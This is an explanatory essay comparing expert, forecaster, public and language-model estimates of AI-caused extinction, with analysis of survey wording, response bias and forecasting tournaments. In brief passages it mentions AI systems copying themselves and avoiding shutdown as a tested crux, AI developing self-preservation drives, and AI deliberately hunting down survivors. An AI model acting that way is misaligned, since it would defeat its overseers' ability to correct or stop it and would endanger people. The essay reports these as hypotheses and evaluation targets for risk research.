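| "future AI advances" | none | about half | 5% |
| "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | none | about a quarter | 10% |
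| "future AI advances" | "within the next 100 years" | about a quarter | 5% |

The mean estimate was 16.2% when the question set no time limit and 14.4% when it asked about the next hundred years. The estimate should be lower for a limited period, but the small gap suggests that researchers who expect a catastrophe mostly expect it within a century.

The control wording drew higher estimates than the general one, which is odd because it describes a narrower event. Any catastrophe caused by people's inability to control AI is also caused by AI advances, so the narrower event can't be more probable. No respondent contradicted themselves, because nobody saw both versions, but two random halves of the same group still shouldn't differ in this way.

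Chance is unlikely to explain the difference between the wordings. Grace and colleagues report that up to 51.4% of respondents gave at least a 10% probability. That share must belong to the control wording, the only one with a median of 10%. The lowest share among the three wordings was about ten points smaller. With at least 600 or so people in each group, that gap is more than three times the standard error.

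The most likely reason is that the control wording suggests a way for AI to end humanity, while people who read only "future AI advances" have to think of one themselves. Some respondents may also have taken the loss of control as given and estimated only what would follow, which is a conditional probability and should be higher. We can't tell from the survey which explanation is right. The difference is also smaller than "twice as likely" suggests. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a median can jump from 5% to 10% when a modest share of them give a higher answer.

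The mean of 16.2% is more than three times the median of 5% because a minority gave very high answers. On the general wording, at least one researcher in twenty answered 0%, and at least one in twenty answered 70% or more. The figure in "AI researchers think the risk is 5%" is therefore only the middle answer from a very divided group.

AI Impacts also asks everyone about the long-run effects of machines that outperform people at every task. Respondents give a probability to each of several outcomes, the worst being "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for that outcome was 5% in both 2016 and 2023. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, on the website of Soares and Yudkowsky's book, reports that 48% of respondents gave it at least 10% in 2022.

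Many AI researchers who are optimistic overall still see a noticeable chance of an extremely bad outcome. In 2023, 68.3% of survey respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, and 48% of that group put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5% or more.

### The answers from December 2024

For the fourth survey, AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published in the same six venues in 2023. The Hungarian business site Portfolio reports that 2,052 people replied, or about 10%, and that the analysis covers 1,580 of them, after AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake. On the general wording, the mean estimate was 18.3% and the median was 10%.

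Across all three wordings, 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. The shares for the general wording alone may be slightly lower, because respondents gave higher answers to the control wording in 2023.

The median doubled, but this overstates the change, because the mean on the same wording rose by only about two percentage points. The pooled figure of 51% has a sampling error of about 2.5 points either way, so the true share could be just under half, which would put the median below 10%. Researchers probably became somewhat more worried between the autumn of 2023 and the end of 2024, but "between 5% and 10%" describes the middle of the field better than either number alone.

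The answers were also almost two years old when most people heard of them, so they can't reflect anything researchers learned in 2025 or 2026. They are easy to mistake for a reaction to recent events because AI Impacts published them in the month that Jacob Coxon resigned.

On a television programme described in TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute gave the researchers' median as "a 10% chance that this technology kills us all if we keep building it". The survey question also covers futures in which people survive but are disempowered, and it does not include the condition "if we keep building it". Because AI Impacts asks about extinction and disempowerment together, nobody can tell from the answers how much of the 10% is for extinction.

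When asked about the next thirty years, 83% of the same respondents thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46% for powerful AI with badly set goals. Respondents were almost evenly split over the pace of AI development, with 34% preferring faster progress, 34% slower progress and 29% the current speed. But 72% wanted more research on AI safety.

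O'Donovan and colleagues asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question about their main worry, and only 3% named existential risk. Portfolio argues that this is compatible with the AI Impacts figures, since a person can take an extreme risk seriously and still worry more about other problems from day to day. That is possible, but a 10% chance that everyone dies would normally be hard to rank below another worry. Some researchers may be giving a number they don't fully believe, or at least don't act on.

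### Did worried researchers choose to take part?

About 85% of the people AI Impacts wrote to in 2023 didn't answer, and about 90% didn't in 2024. If worried researchers were more likely to reply, the medians are too high.

A low response rate doesn't prove that this happened. AI Impacts cites an analysis of 199 surveys that found a median response rate of 26%, and an expected rate of about 10% for surveys with more than 20,000 invitations. O'Donovan and colleagues got 4%. The AI Impacts rates are therefore ordinary, but a survey with an ordinary rate can still be biased.

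The survey could also be biased if people who dislike the questions quit partway through. Grace works through the worst case for 2023, when about 5% of those who began did not finish. She assumes that a further 5% skipped the extinction question, and that all of these people would have given lower answers than everyone else. The true median would then be the answer now at the 45th percentile, which is also 5%.

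AI Impacts asked respondents how much they had thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. The median estimate was again 5% among those who answered "very little" or "a little", which at most meant that the subject had come up in conversation a few times. These people are unlikely to have taken the survey because they feared extinction. Only 10.3% of respondents said they had thought about the subject "a great deal", so professional AI safety researchers can be at most a small part of the sample.

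These checks are good evidence that the 5% median didn't result from worried people being more likely to respond. They are less informative about people who ignored the survey because they dismiss the topic. A researcher who considers all forecasts about AI pointless may have deleted the invitation, and would then be missing from every subgroup. Grace knows of a few researchers who declined because of their opinions. A very small informal poll suggested that such researchers could make up around 10% of non-respondents, which she thinks is too high. Even if 10% is right and all of them would have answered close to zero, the median would stay at 5% as long as the other non-respondents resemble the people who replied.

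Differences in response rates between demographic groups don't clearly bias the results in one direction. Women were about two-thirds as likely to respond as the average researcher, and they expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad. Researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates also responded less often but gave higher probabilities of extinction or disempowerment, so their lower response rate made the results look less alarming.

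The 10% median from 2024 is much less secure. A tenth of the researchers AI Impacts invited replied. If 51% of them gave an answer of at least 10%, the median for everyone invited would be below 10% if just under half of the other nine tenths would have answered that high. A bias too small for any of these checks to detect could cause that, though it would probably only move the median back towards 5%.

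Staff at frontier companies (those building the most capable models) are probably under-represented. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts expects this because they publish less and less in the venues where it finds people to survey. It isn't obvious which way this shifts the result. Frontier staff know more about the newest systems, and some, like Hubinger, are very worried. Others may have joined because they weren't worried, and all of them have a financial interest in AI going ahead.

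Critics have also objected to the survey's questions and its backers. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes a concern that asking researchers about extinction in this way promotes the idea that the survey is meant to measure, and discusses the influence of effective altruism. Grace replies that money for such surveys is easy to find, so she has little reason to please a funder, and that much of it goes to paying respondents, to reduce bias. The control wording shows that the critics are right that a question can influence the answers. But respondents could answer zero, and at least one in twenty of them did.

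A better objection is that the respondents aren't experts on extinction. In a forum thread, *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, one participant doubted that so broad a group could all have relevant expertise. Another answered that "expert" had never meant expertise about risk, and that few respondents had thought at length about the long-term effects of AI. Respondents who had barely considered the subject are less likely to have taken the survey out of worry, but their 5% is also weaker evidence about AI. Some may have used "5%" for something they think far less likely.

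Grace calls the answers rough estimates. She thinks they are mainly useful for rebutting the claim that nobody who works in AI is worried about extinction, and for that purpose it hardly matters whether the median is 5% or 10%.

### Asking other people

Other groups have answered similar questions, with very different results.

| Who answered | How they came to answer | Median |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | had published in one of six venues | 5% |
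| AI researchers, December 2024 | had published in one of six venues | 10% |
| 59 AI safety leaders, February 2026 | attended a summit on existential security | 25% |
| 89 members of a Harvard audience, March 2026 | came to a talk on AI and extinction | 40–60% before, 60–80% after |
| 241 language models, November 2026 | were available through one commercial platform | 10% |

The 59 safety leaders are those who answered at the 2026 Summit on Existential Security and agreed to make their answers public. People rarely build a career on preventing a disaster they consider negligible or very distant, so their median was likely to be higher than that of AI researchers in general. They have also studied the arguments far longer than most respondents to the AI Impacts surveys. The gap between 10% and 25% could reflect their knowledge or their reason for entering the field, and the survey doesn't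 show which. At least half of these leaders put the risk at 25% or lower, so near-certainty of doom isn't the typical view even among people who work on preventing it.

The Harvard audience was more pessimistic than the safety leaders. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of that audience. Nate Soares presented the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, raised counterarguments. About 180 people attended, and 89 completed the survey both before and after the event.

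The median answer was already in the 40–60% range before Soares spoke. The book's title probably had a large effect on who came, since people who think the danger is absurd seldom attend a talk about it. Kestin and Soares also changed AI Impacts' general wording by telling people to assume that companies would develop AI "largely unimpeded by external intervention". That condition should raise the answers of people who expect governments to intervene. Respondents chose from seven ranges instead of writing a number, and only two of the ranges were below 20%, which may have made high answers seem normal.

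After the event, the median was in the 60–80% range. The mean, which Kestin and Soares calculated from the midpoints of the ranges, rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of people didn't change their answer. The effect was strongest among newcomers. Of the fifteen people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate and two lowered it, though ten people are too few to show a pattern. The newcomers may have learned something important or only heard a persuasive speaker. Either way, an hour changed many of their estimates, so the results of a survey of newcomers will depend on what they have heard lately.

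The news site Cybernews surveyed AI researchers from 1 to 9 October 2026, about three weeks after Coxon's resignation. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) appears to cover the same survey, and reported in November that more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that the 103 participants had published or contributed to work on AI, including preprints, which is a looser requirement than a paper in one of six leading venues.

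Cybernews asked for a probability, and Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that more than four in ten respondents put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe this century at 10% or higher. That is fairly close to the 51% from AI Impacts, since a sample of 103 has a margin of error of almost ten points. But "catastrophe" may include far milder outcomes than extinction. More strikingly, 30.4% found it very plausible, and another 33.3% somewhat plausible, that self-improving AI would be a major risk to humanity within five years. These answers can't be read as probabilities, because a person can call something somewhat plausible and give it 2% or 40%.

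All of these surveys count only people who were willing to answer. The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the chance that advanced AI would cause extinction, or a comparable permanent loss of human control, before 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that three mathematics professors at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg gave 60–80%, while others considered the risk low and the evidence for it very weak. Another group said too little is known to make an estimate. Some of the researchers who take the AI Impacts survey presumably agree with that group, but they are asked for a percentage, and nearly all of them give one.

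### What language models answer

In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 language models (the systems behind chatbots) from 33 developers the general version of the AI Impacts question. He asked each model for a probability, a 90% confidence range, the most likely cause and a short explanation. He repeated every query five times and gave the models no web access.

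The models' median answer was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of their answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%. Answers from the 1,321 researchers who had been asked the same question in 2023 varied five times as much, with the middle 90% ranging from 0% to 70%.

Agreement between 241 models is much weaker evidence than agreement between 241 people who had each studied the question. The models learned from overlapping collections of human writing, probably including published estimates of this risk, and their developers then trained them further in similar ways. About 18% of the models' explanations referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or the like. Kauk concludes that the models are probably repeating some average of what people have written. The match with the researchers' 10% from December 2024 may be a coincidence. AI Impacts didn't publish that result until September 2026, when at least half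 of the models were already on the market, and newer models didn't give higher answers than older ones.

Some of the results are harder to explain as an average. More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates. A typical model answered about 7% at the cheapest end of the price range and about 13% at the most expensive end. When models spent longer reasoning, their best guess barely moved, but the upper end of their range rose. Kauk suggests that more capable models may have more information about their own capabilities, though he says his results don't show this. A simpler explanation is that larger models have learned more from the writing of people who worry about AI, and imitate it better.

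In 88% of their answers, the models chose loss of control over AI as the cause of extinction, and they almost never chose malicious use by people. But when Cybernews asked its researchers for the main danger of the next ten years, malicious use was the most common answer, at 37.9%. The two questions differ, since the greatest danger of the next decade needn't be the most likely cause of extinction. Still, the models' near-unanimous answers are closer to the literature on existential risk than to the views of a mixed group of researchers.

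Chatbots' answers may matter more to the public than the surveys behind them, because asking a chatbot is easier than reading a paper. Someone who asks a chatbot for its p(doom) will probably get a figure near 10%, and won't learn from it that the researchers' answers ranged from zero to more than 70%.

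## What do trained forecasters answer, and why do the two sides stay apart?

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how people make predictions and how to score them, paid AI experts and superforecasters to argue for months about the probability of human extinction. Most people who answer a survey on the subject spend a few minutes on it and never have to defend their answers. Superforecasters are people researchers have picked for their accuracy on earlier questions, mostly short-range ones about politics and economics. By the end, neither group had persuaded the other. The median AI expert gave human extinction from AI by 2100 a probability of 3%, and the median superforecaster gave it 0.38%.

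### A tournament that paid for persuasion

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 and had 169 participants, including specialists in other dangers such as nuclear weapons. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, describes four stages, in which participants refined their own forecasts and wrote down their reasons in teams. Eighty-eight superforecasters and 29 AI experts answered the question on extinction from AI.

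Forecasting contests normally pay the people who turn out to be right, but that doesn't work for a question about 2100, and even less for extinction, because nobody would be left to pay or collect. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who pioneered research on superforecasters, proposed in *Improving judgments of existential risk* (2022) also testing how well forecasters predict each other's judgements, which organisers can check immediately. In this method, called reciprocal scoring, each participant gives a probability and also guesses what the experts and the superforecasters will say, and the closest guesses score best. FRI used it for questions that reached beyond 2030, and gave prizes for good written arguments.

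The tournament counted humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people were left. It also asked about catastrophes, which it defined as more than 10% of humanity dying within five years. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *The Extinction Tournament* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023), doubted that anything in recorded history would meet the second definition, since the Mongol conquests and the Black Death each killed about a fifth of the world's population but took decades. Neither definition covers a world where billions of people survive but are disempowered, while AI Impacts' survey question does, so the tournament experts' 3% and the surveyed researchers' 5% are answers to different questions.

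| Event caused by AI | Who answered | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 10% of humans die within five years | superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Over 10% of humans die within five years | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Fewer than 5,000 people remain | superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Fewer than 5,000 people remain | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

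The two groups' estimates are much closer, in relative terms, over long periods than over short ones. The experts' median probability of extinction is 200 times the superforecasters' for 2030, 37 times for 2050 and 8 times for 2100.

The two groups also seem to disagree more about whether AI will cause a catastrophe than about how bad one would be. The experts' median for extinction by 2100 is 25% of their median for catastrophe, and the superforecasters' is 18% of theirs. Dividing one median by another is a crude measure. For nuclear weapons, the superforecasters put catastrophe at 4% and extinction at 0.074%, a ratio of under 2%. They thought a nuclear war more likely than AI to kill a tenth of humanity, but much less likely to kill everyone. Alexander suggests that this may be because AI could deliberately hunt down survivors.

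FRI asked both groups how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of a hundred new researchers, among threats to humanity. Both gave AI the largest share, even though the superforecasters' estimate of the risk was low.

Estimates varied enormously within each group. Among superforecasters who gave a nonzero answer, the highest estimate for 2100 was about 100 billion times the lowest. At least a tenth of the superforecasters gave one in five million or less. All but two of the AI experts gave estimates between one in a thousand and near certainty, and those two gave far lower ones. Many superforecasters would therefore reject their own group's median of 0.38% as strongly as they reject the experts' 3%.

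### What they argued about

Much of the debate was about whether advanced AI would arrive in time, and whether it could practically kill everyone. Those who doubted that it could argued that the logistics would be extremely hard, since millions of people live in remote places, and that an AI would gain little from the effort of reaching them. Others replied that an AI could use engineered pathogens, nuclear weapons, attacks on supply chains or technologies not yet invented, and that it might need to succeed only once. Some teams also considered unintended deaths, for example if AI systems cool the planet to suit their own needs.

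Participants disagreed about how people would use AI as well as about the technology itself. Some expected governments and companies to keep AI out of critical systems because giving it control would look risky, while others expected them to give it control because doing so would be much more efficient.

The two sides disagree mostly about what would happen once AGI exists, and less about when it will arrive. After the tournament, FRI asked participants to assume that AGI arrives by 2070, defining it as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour, or a change just as profound. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%. The experts' median was still six times the superforecasters', compared with about nine times before. The comparison is imperfect because the new question asked about extinction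 from any cause.

### Why so few people changed their minds

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023) reports that few participants changed their minds, even among the most active, despite financial incentives to persuade others. In May 2023, after the release of GPT-4, the institute contacted a few of the forecasters again, and according to Alexander they mostly kept their estimates.

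Some of the reasons are mundane. Peter McCluskey, one of the more worried superforecasters, wrote that the organisers had spread the persuasion too thinly over 59 questions, and that he would have preferred to argue about a few central ones. Many other superforecasters thought recent AI progress was the same hype that had led to earlier disappointments, and he couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. His main success was with someone who thought it a great mystery how an AI could understand causes. McCluskey pointed this person to Judea Pearl's work, but suspected that many similar objections went undiscussed.

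Other participants, commenting on the announcement, remembered waiting more than a week for a reply and struggling through teammates' hurried notes. One was on a team of about a dozen people, most of whom used anonymous usernames. People rarely give up a worldview under those conditions, so the tournament probably understates how much argument can change people's minds.

The two groups also had different backgrounds. According to figures that readers quoted from the full report, 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended an effective altruism meetup, and 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The experts who stayed to the end were probably unusually committed to the subject. McCluskey, who met only a small fraction of the participants, noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. The 3% estimate therefore comes from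 a small group, many of them from a community already worried about AI, and AI researchers in general might have given a different figure.

In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, the journal article on the tournament, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest a less flattering explanation for the stalemate, that people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, and do so more freely when no outcome is likely to embarrass them soon. In support, they report that the people most convinced of AI risk made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and overestimated how worried others were about the long run. They write that the stalemate would be more puzzling if participants had been weighing evidence methodically, as probability theory recommends.

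The pattern in the forecasts isn't good evidence of bias, because people who sincerely believe that later AI will be dangerous would produce it too. Evan Hubinger thinks current models pose little risk and later ones a great deal, so his short-range forecasts should look ordinary. Participants' misjudgement of what other people think is harder to excuse, because they had months to find out.

Participants who were better at predicting other people's forecasts, a skill measured by reciprocal scoring, tended to give lower risks. The top fifth of superforecasters on this measure had a median of 0.088% for extinction by 2100, and the top fifth of AI experts (only five people) had a median of 0.24%. If people who predict others' forecasts well also predict events well, this favours the low estimates.

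However, the superforecasters' higher scores may have a simpler explanation. Hadshar notes that they scored better only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a small social group whose members have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with each other. The groups were about equally good at predicting the experts. People also tend to assume that others think as they do, and a sceptic who assumed this would have predicted the superforecasters' answers well.

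Alexander, who had not taken part, did lower his estimate of the probability of extinction from AI after reading the results, from 33% to 20–25%. He said he would have lowered it further if the sceptical arguments McCluskey described had been better.

### The forecasts that have come due

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) scored the forecasts on those questions. Both groups had underestimated AI. The institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025), gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

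| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions from many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

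The experts did better on all four questions. A reader who began with no opinion about which group understood AI progress better can treat each ratio as odds in the experts' favour, from about 2.2 to 1 for QuALITY to 3.7 to 1 for the Olympiad. Much the same improvement in language models led to all four results, so they aren't separate pieces of evidence, and combined odds of a few to one are more reasonable than the 65 to 1 or so that comes from multiplying the ratios.

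Over all 38 questions, the groups were about equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which could easily be chance. Climate technology was one area where the experts did worse than the superforecasters, because the optimism about technology that had helped them on AI led them to overestimate progress by more. They expected facilities that capture carbon dioxide from the air to remove 0.60 million tonnes in 2024, and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million.

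Individual forecasters in both groups easily beat educated members of the public, but they failed to beat two simple rules: assume that nothing changes, or assume that the current trend continues. FRI explains that many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The rules wouldn't help predict an unprecedented event, but their success shows that most of the accuracy on these questions required little insight.

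FRI had hoped to learn whether more accurate forecasters were more or less worried, but the correlations between accuracy and estimates of long-term risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. So the experts can't cite the record on AI benchmarks as proof that their 3% is right, and the superforecasters can no longer claim that people with better judgement give lower estimates. More questions will be resolved in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. The experts put the chance of that at 9% and the superforecasters at 1%.

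### Eight weeks with the other side

The tournament left open whether its participants still disagreed because they had not argued enough. In April and May 2023, FRI tried again with an adversarial collaboration, a study that people who disagree carry out together. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the study and summarises the longer report *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. Of the 22 participants, eleven were sceptics (nine superforecasters and two domain experts) and eleven were worried domain experts. FRI found the worried experts through the wider effective altruism community and through staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project.

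The participants read background material, made forecasts, and debated online and on video calls for eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median worried participant spent 31. At the start, the worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 25%, and the sceptics' was 0.10%. By the end, the medians were 20% and 0.12%.

Little of even that small change came from the debate. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to pay attention to AI risk after GPT-4 came out. FRI recruited these participants because they disagreed so strongly, so the size of the gap between them doesn't show how far experts and superforecasters differ in general.

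Existential catastrophe here meant only extinction or a collapse that, for at least a million years, keeps the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year. A future in which machines rule a large and prosperous human population wouldn't count. Some people who fear disempowerment more than death would therefore give a lower probability to this question than their usual p(doom).

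Rosenberg and colleagues found moderate evidence against the idea that the two camps simply misunderstood each other, because each could summarise the other's arguments well. They traced the disagreement to different starting assumptions. The sceptics reasoned that the world usually changes slowly, so a rapid end to humanity is unlikely, while the worried group started from the extinctions of large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. Any estimate by comparison has to choose between these reference classes, and eight weeks of discussion didn't change either camp's choice. The worried group also put more trust in theoretical arguments with many steps, which the sceptics considered a poor guide to the future.

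### The search for a question that would settle it

The participants' main task was to find cruxes, meaning questions with an answer by about 2030 that would change people's estimates for 2100 as much as possible. Rosenberg and colleagues give an example of how much a fairly good one would do. Someone who puts catastrophe at 25% considers an event with a 20% chance of happening. If it happens, they will drop to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, they will rise to 29.7%. The average of the two, weighted by their chances, is

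0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% ≈ 25%,

which is where they began. It has to be, because a person who expects on average to be more worried later should be more worried already. For a sceptic who starts at 1%, an equally informative event would move the estimate to 3.37% or 0.41%. At least half the people in each camp had a question about that informative or better.

Learning the answer to a question can change both people's forecasts without bringing them closer together. If they think an event is equally likely, each expects their own forecast to stay the same on average after learning whether it happens, so they can't expect the gap between them to shrink. They can expect it to shrink only if they also disagree about how likely the event is, because then the outcome will surprise one of them more than the other.

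The question expected to narrow the gap most was whether METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI can do things like copy itself without help and avoid being shut down. Sceptics said a real demonstration would affect them in a way that theory hadn't, and the worried participants would become somewhat less concerned if years went by without one. For a typical pair, learning the answer was expected to narrow the gap from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by roughly 5%.

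This result is discouraging for anyone who hopes the next few years will settle the argument. But it is an estimate of the average effect, and an unlikely event could still have a large one. Participants also considered each event separately, so the study doesn't show what they would conclude if several warning signs appeared together.

The two camps mostly had different cruxes. The worried participants' strongest cruxes were about progress in alignment research, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and AI systems visibly seeking power. Neither faster economic growth from AI nor progress in many of its ordinary abilities was a strong crux. This fits the tournament's results, where most of the gap between the camps' forecasts remained even when they assumed AGI would be developed.

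Both groups also found it highly informative whether their own peers would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is probably because people expect a trusted colleague to change their mind only for a good reason. But if everyone waits for the people they trust to change their minds first, a group's views can stay the same for a long time.

### Agreement over a thousand years

The two camps gave much closer estimates when FRI asked about the next thousand years and a wider range of harms, which included extinction, the loss of half the human population, and average well-being below 4 out of 10. The sceptics' median was 30% and the worried group's was 40%. These figures cover the whole range of harms, so the 30% isn't the sceptics' estimate for extinction alone. Because FRI extended the period and widened the event at the same time, we can't tell how much each change narrowed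 the gap.

Both camps thought it very likely that by 2100 AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work (90% for the sceptics and 88% for the worried group). But when FRI asked in what year AI would replace humans as the main force deciding what happens in the world, the worried group's median was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. Some sceptics thought that AI would also need strong physical abilities to do severe harm, or that a long tail of tasks would still require people.

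Societies could make many mistakes and correct them if they had four centuries to adapt, but they might not get the chance in twenty years. This difference in expected speed explains much of the gap between 0.12% and 20%, along with disagreements about how often AI systems will develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society will respond.

Several sceptics didn't find their own estimates reassuring. One wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another thought a 1% chance of losing most of humanity justified the same policies as a 25% chance.

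### Tool or agent

FRI's participants had time to learn each other's arguments, but many AI researchers have never encountered the worried side's arguments. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people, about 10% of those he emailed. Most were academic researchers, many found through their NeurIPS papers. About one in ten were AI safety researchers, most from a fellowship in Cambridge.

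Field asked respondents how far they agreed with nine statements and found that their answers tended to fall into two patterns. In one, people see AI as a controllable tool. They tend to agree that future systems won't have goals of their own, that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. In the other, people see AI as an uncontrollable agent, more like a new species than software, and tend to agree that sufficiently advanced systems will develop drives for self-preservation.

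Field calls these two world views, but that division may be too neat. The diagram behind the claim links any two beliefs with a correlation of at least 0.25, which is fairly weak, so many people must hold some beliefs from each view. Of all respondents, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both. The two answers are compatible, because a person can think a danger is exaggerated and still worth some concern.

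The respondents knew much less about safety research than about their own field. A third had never heard of the alignment problem or had only heard of it, and 63% said the same of instrumental convergence, which is the name for the idea that Carlsmith's argument starts from, that power helps with almost any goal. (The paper's abstract says that only 21% had heard of it, which doesn't agree with the table of results.)

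The least worried respondents were also the least familiar with these concepts, and Field concludes that better communication should start by explaining them. But the survey can't show that learning the arguments makes people worried. People who are already worried have more reason to read about the danger, and the safety researchers Field recruited were bound to be worried and familiar with the arguments. The adversarial collaboration is a better test, and its sceptics' final estimate was 0.12% after a median of 80 hours' work. Unfamiliarity may explain why some researchers dismiss the subject, but it can't be the main reason well-informed people disagree.

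### What the expert panel said in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) now runs a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public, which answers new questions every few months. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the panel's ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The panel considered a catastrophe in which AI directly causes the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the same threshold as in the tournament. More than seven billion people could survive such a catastrophe, so it isn't the same as extinction.

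The answers also depend on how fast AI is assumed to improve up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is still only a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The 2% and 10% are the experts' medians for each scenario, so their overall estimate for the century would depend on how likely they think each scenario is. Someone who thought the two equally likely, and ruled out anything in between, would put the overall risk at 6%. The figures for extinction should be much lower. In the 2022 tournament, the medians for extinction by 2100 were between 18% and 25% of the medians for catastrophe. If the same ratio held here, 10% would become about 2%, though the tournament's answers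 came from different people under different assumptions.

The tournament's AI experts had estimated a 12% chance of such a catastrophe by 2100, without assuming rapid progress. The panel's experts gave a lower estimate even when they assumed rapid progress. The difference probably reflects who was in each group more than experts becoming less worried, since only 30 AI experts answered that question in the tournament.

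FRI also asked about a much smaller event, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, and the usual order of the groups reversed. The median superforecaster gave it 70%, the median expert 62% and the median member of the public 35%. Superforecasters evidently don't give low probabilities to every alarming event, and their low estimates in the tournament were for harm on a scale that nobody has seen.

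Panellists on both sides agreed that faster progress is more dangerous because it leaves less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would come first and frighten governments into acting before a tenth of humanity had died. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that, by 2030, the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union will block the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds.

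## How do the wording of the question and the method of averaging change the result?

Alongside its 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) surveyed 912 college graduates. Their median probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 2%, between the superforecasters' 0.38% and the AI experts' 3%. When FRI asked the same people again in a different format, the median fell to 1 in 30 million.

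The second answer is 600,000 times lower than the first. By comparison, eight weeks of debate in FRI's later study moved both camps only slightly. A published p(doom) can therefore depend more on how the question was asked than on what the respondents know about AI. When many people answer, it also depends on how the organisers combine their answers.

### Percentages and "1 in X"

In the first survey, participants gave percentages. In the second, FRI began by showing them ten events with known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning in one's lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). Participants then filled in the X in "1 in X" for each risk.

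| Event by 2100 | Median as a percentage | Median as "1 in X", after the examples |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million |
| Human extinction from AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million |

In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, the economist who led the research, suggests that people who give a low percentage often don't know the difference between 2% and 1 in 300,000, because little in daily life is that rare. He recalls an interview in which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, said she had to be an optimist about AI. When the interviewer asked whether she meant there was no chance of extinction, she put the chance at about 15%.

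FRI changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so nobody can tell which change lowered the answers. The examples probably had some effect. When FRI later repeated the exercise without the lowest-probability examples, several participants chose the lowest number still on the list. They may have meant only that extinction from AI was as unlikely as any example FRI could give.

Many respondents probably had no number in mind, only a feeling that extinction was very unlikely, and they gave different numbers depending on the format of the question. The typical respondent is unlikely to have believed the second answer, even though people gave it after seeing what small probabilities look like. At a constant rate, a 1 in 15 million chance of extinction by 2100 means that humanity would last more than a billion years on average, and no mammal species has come close to lasting that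 long.

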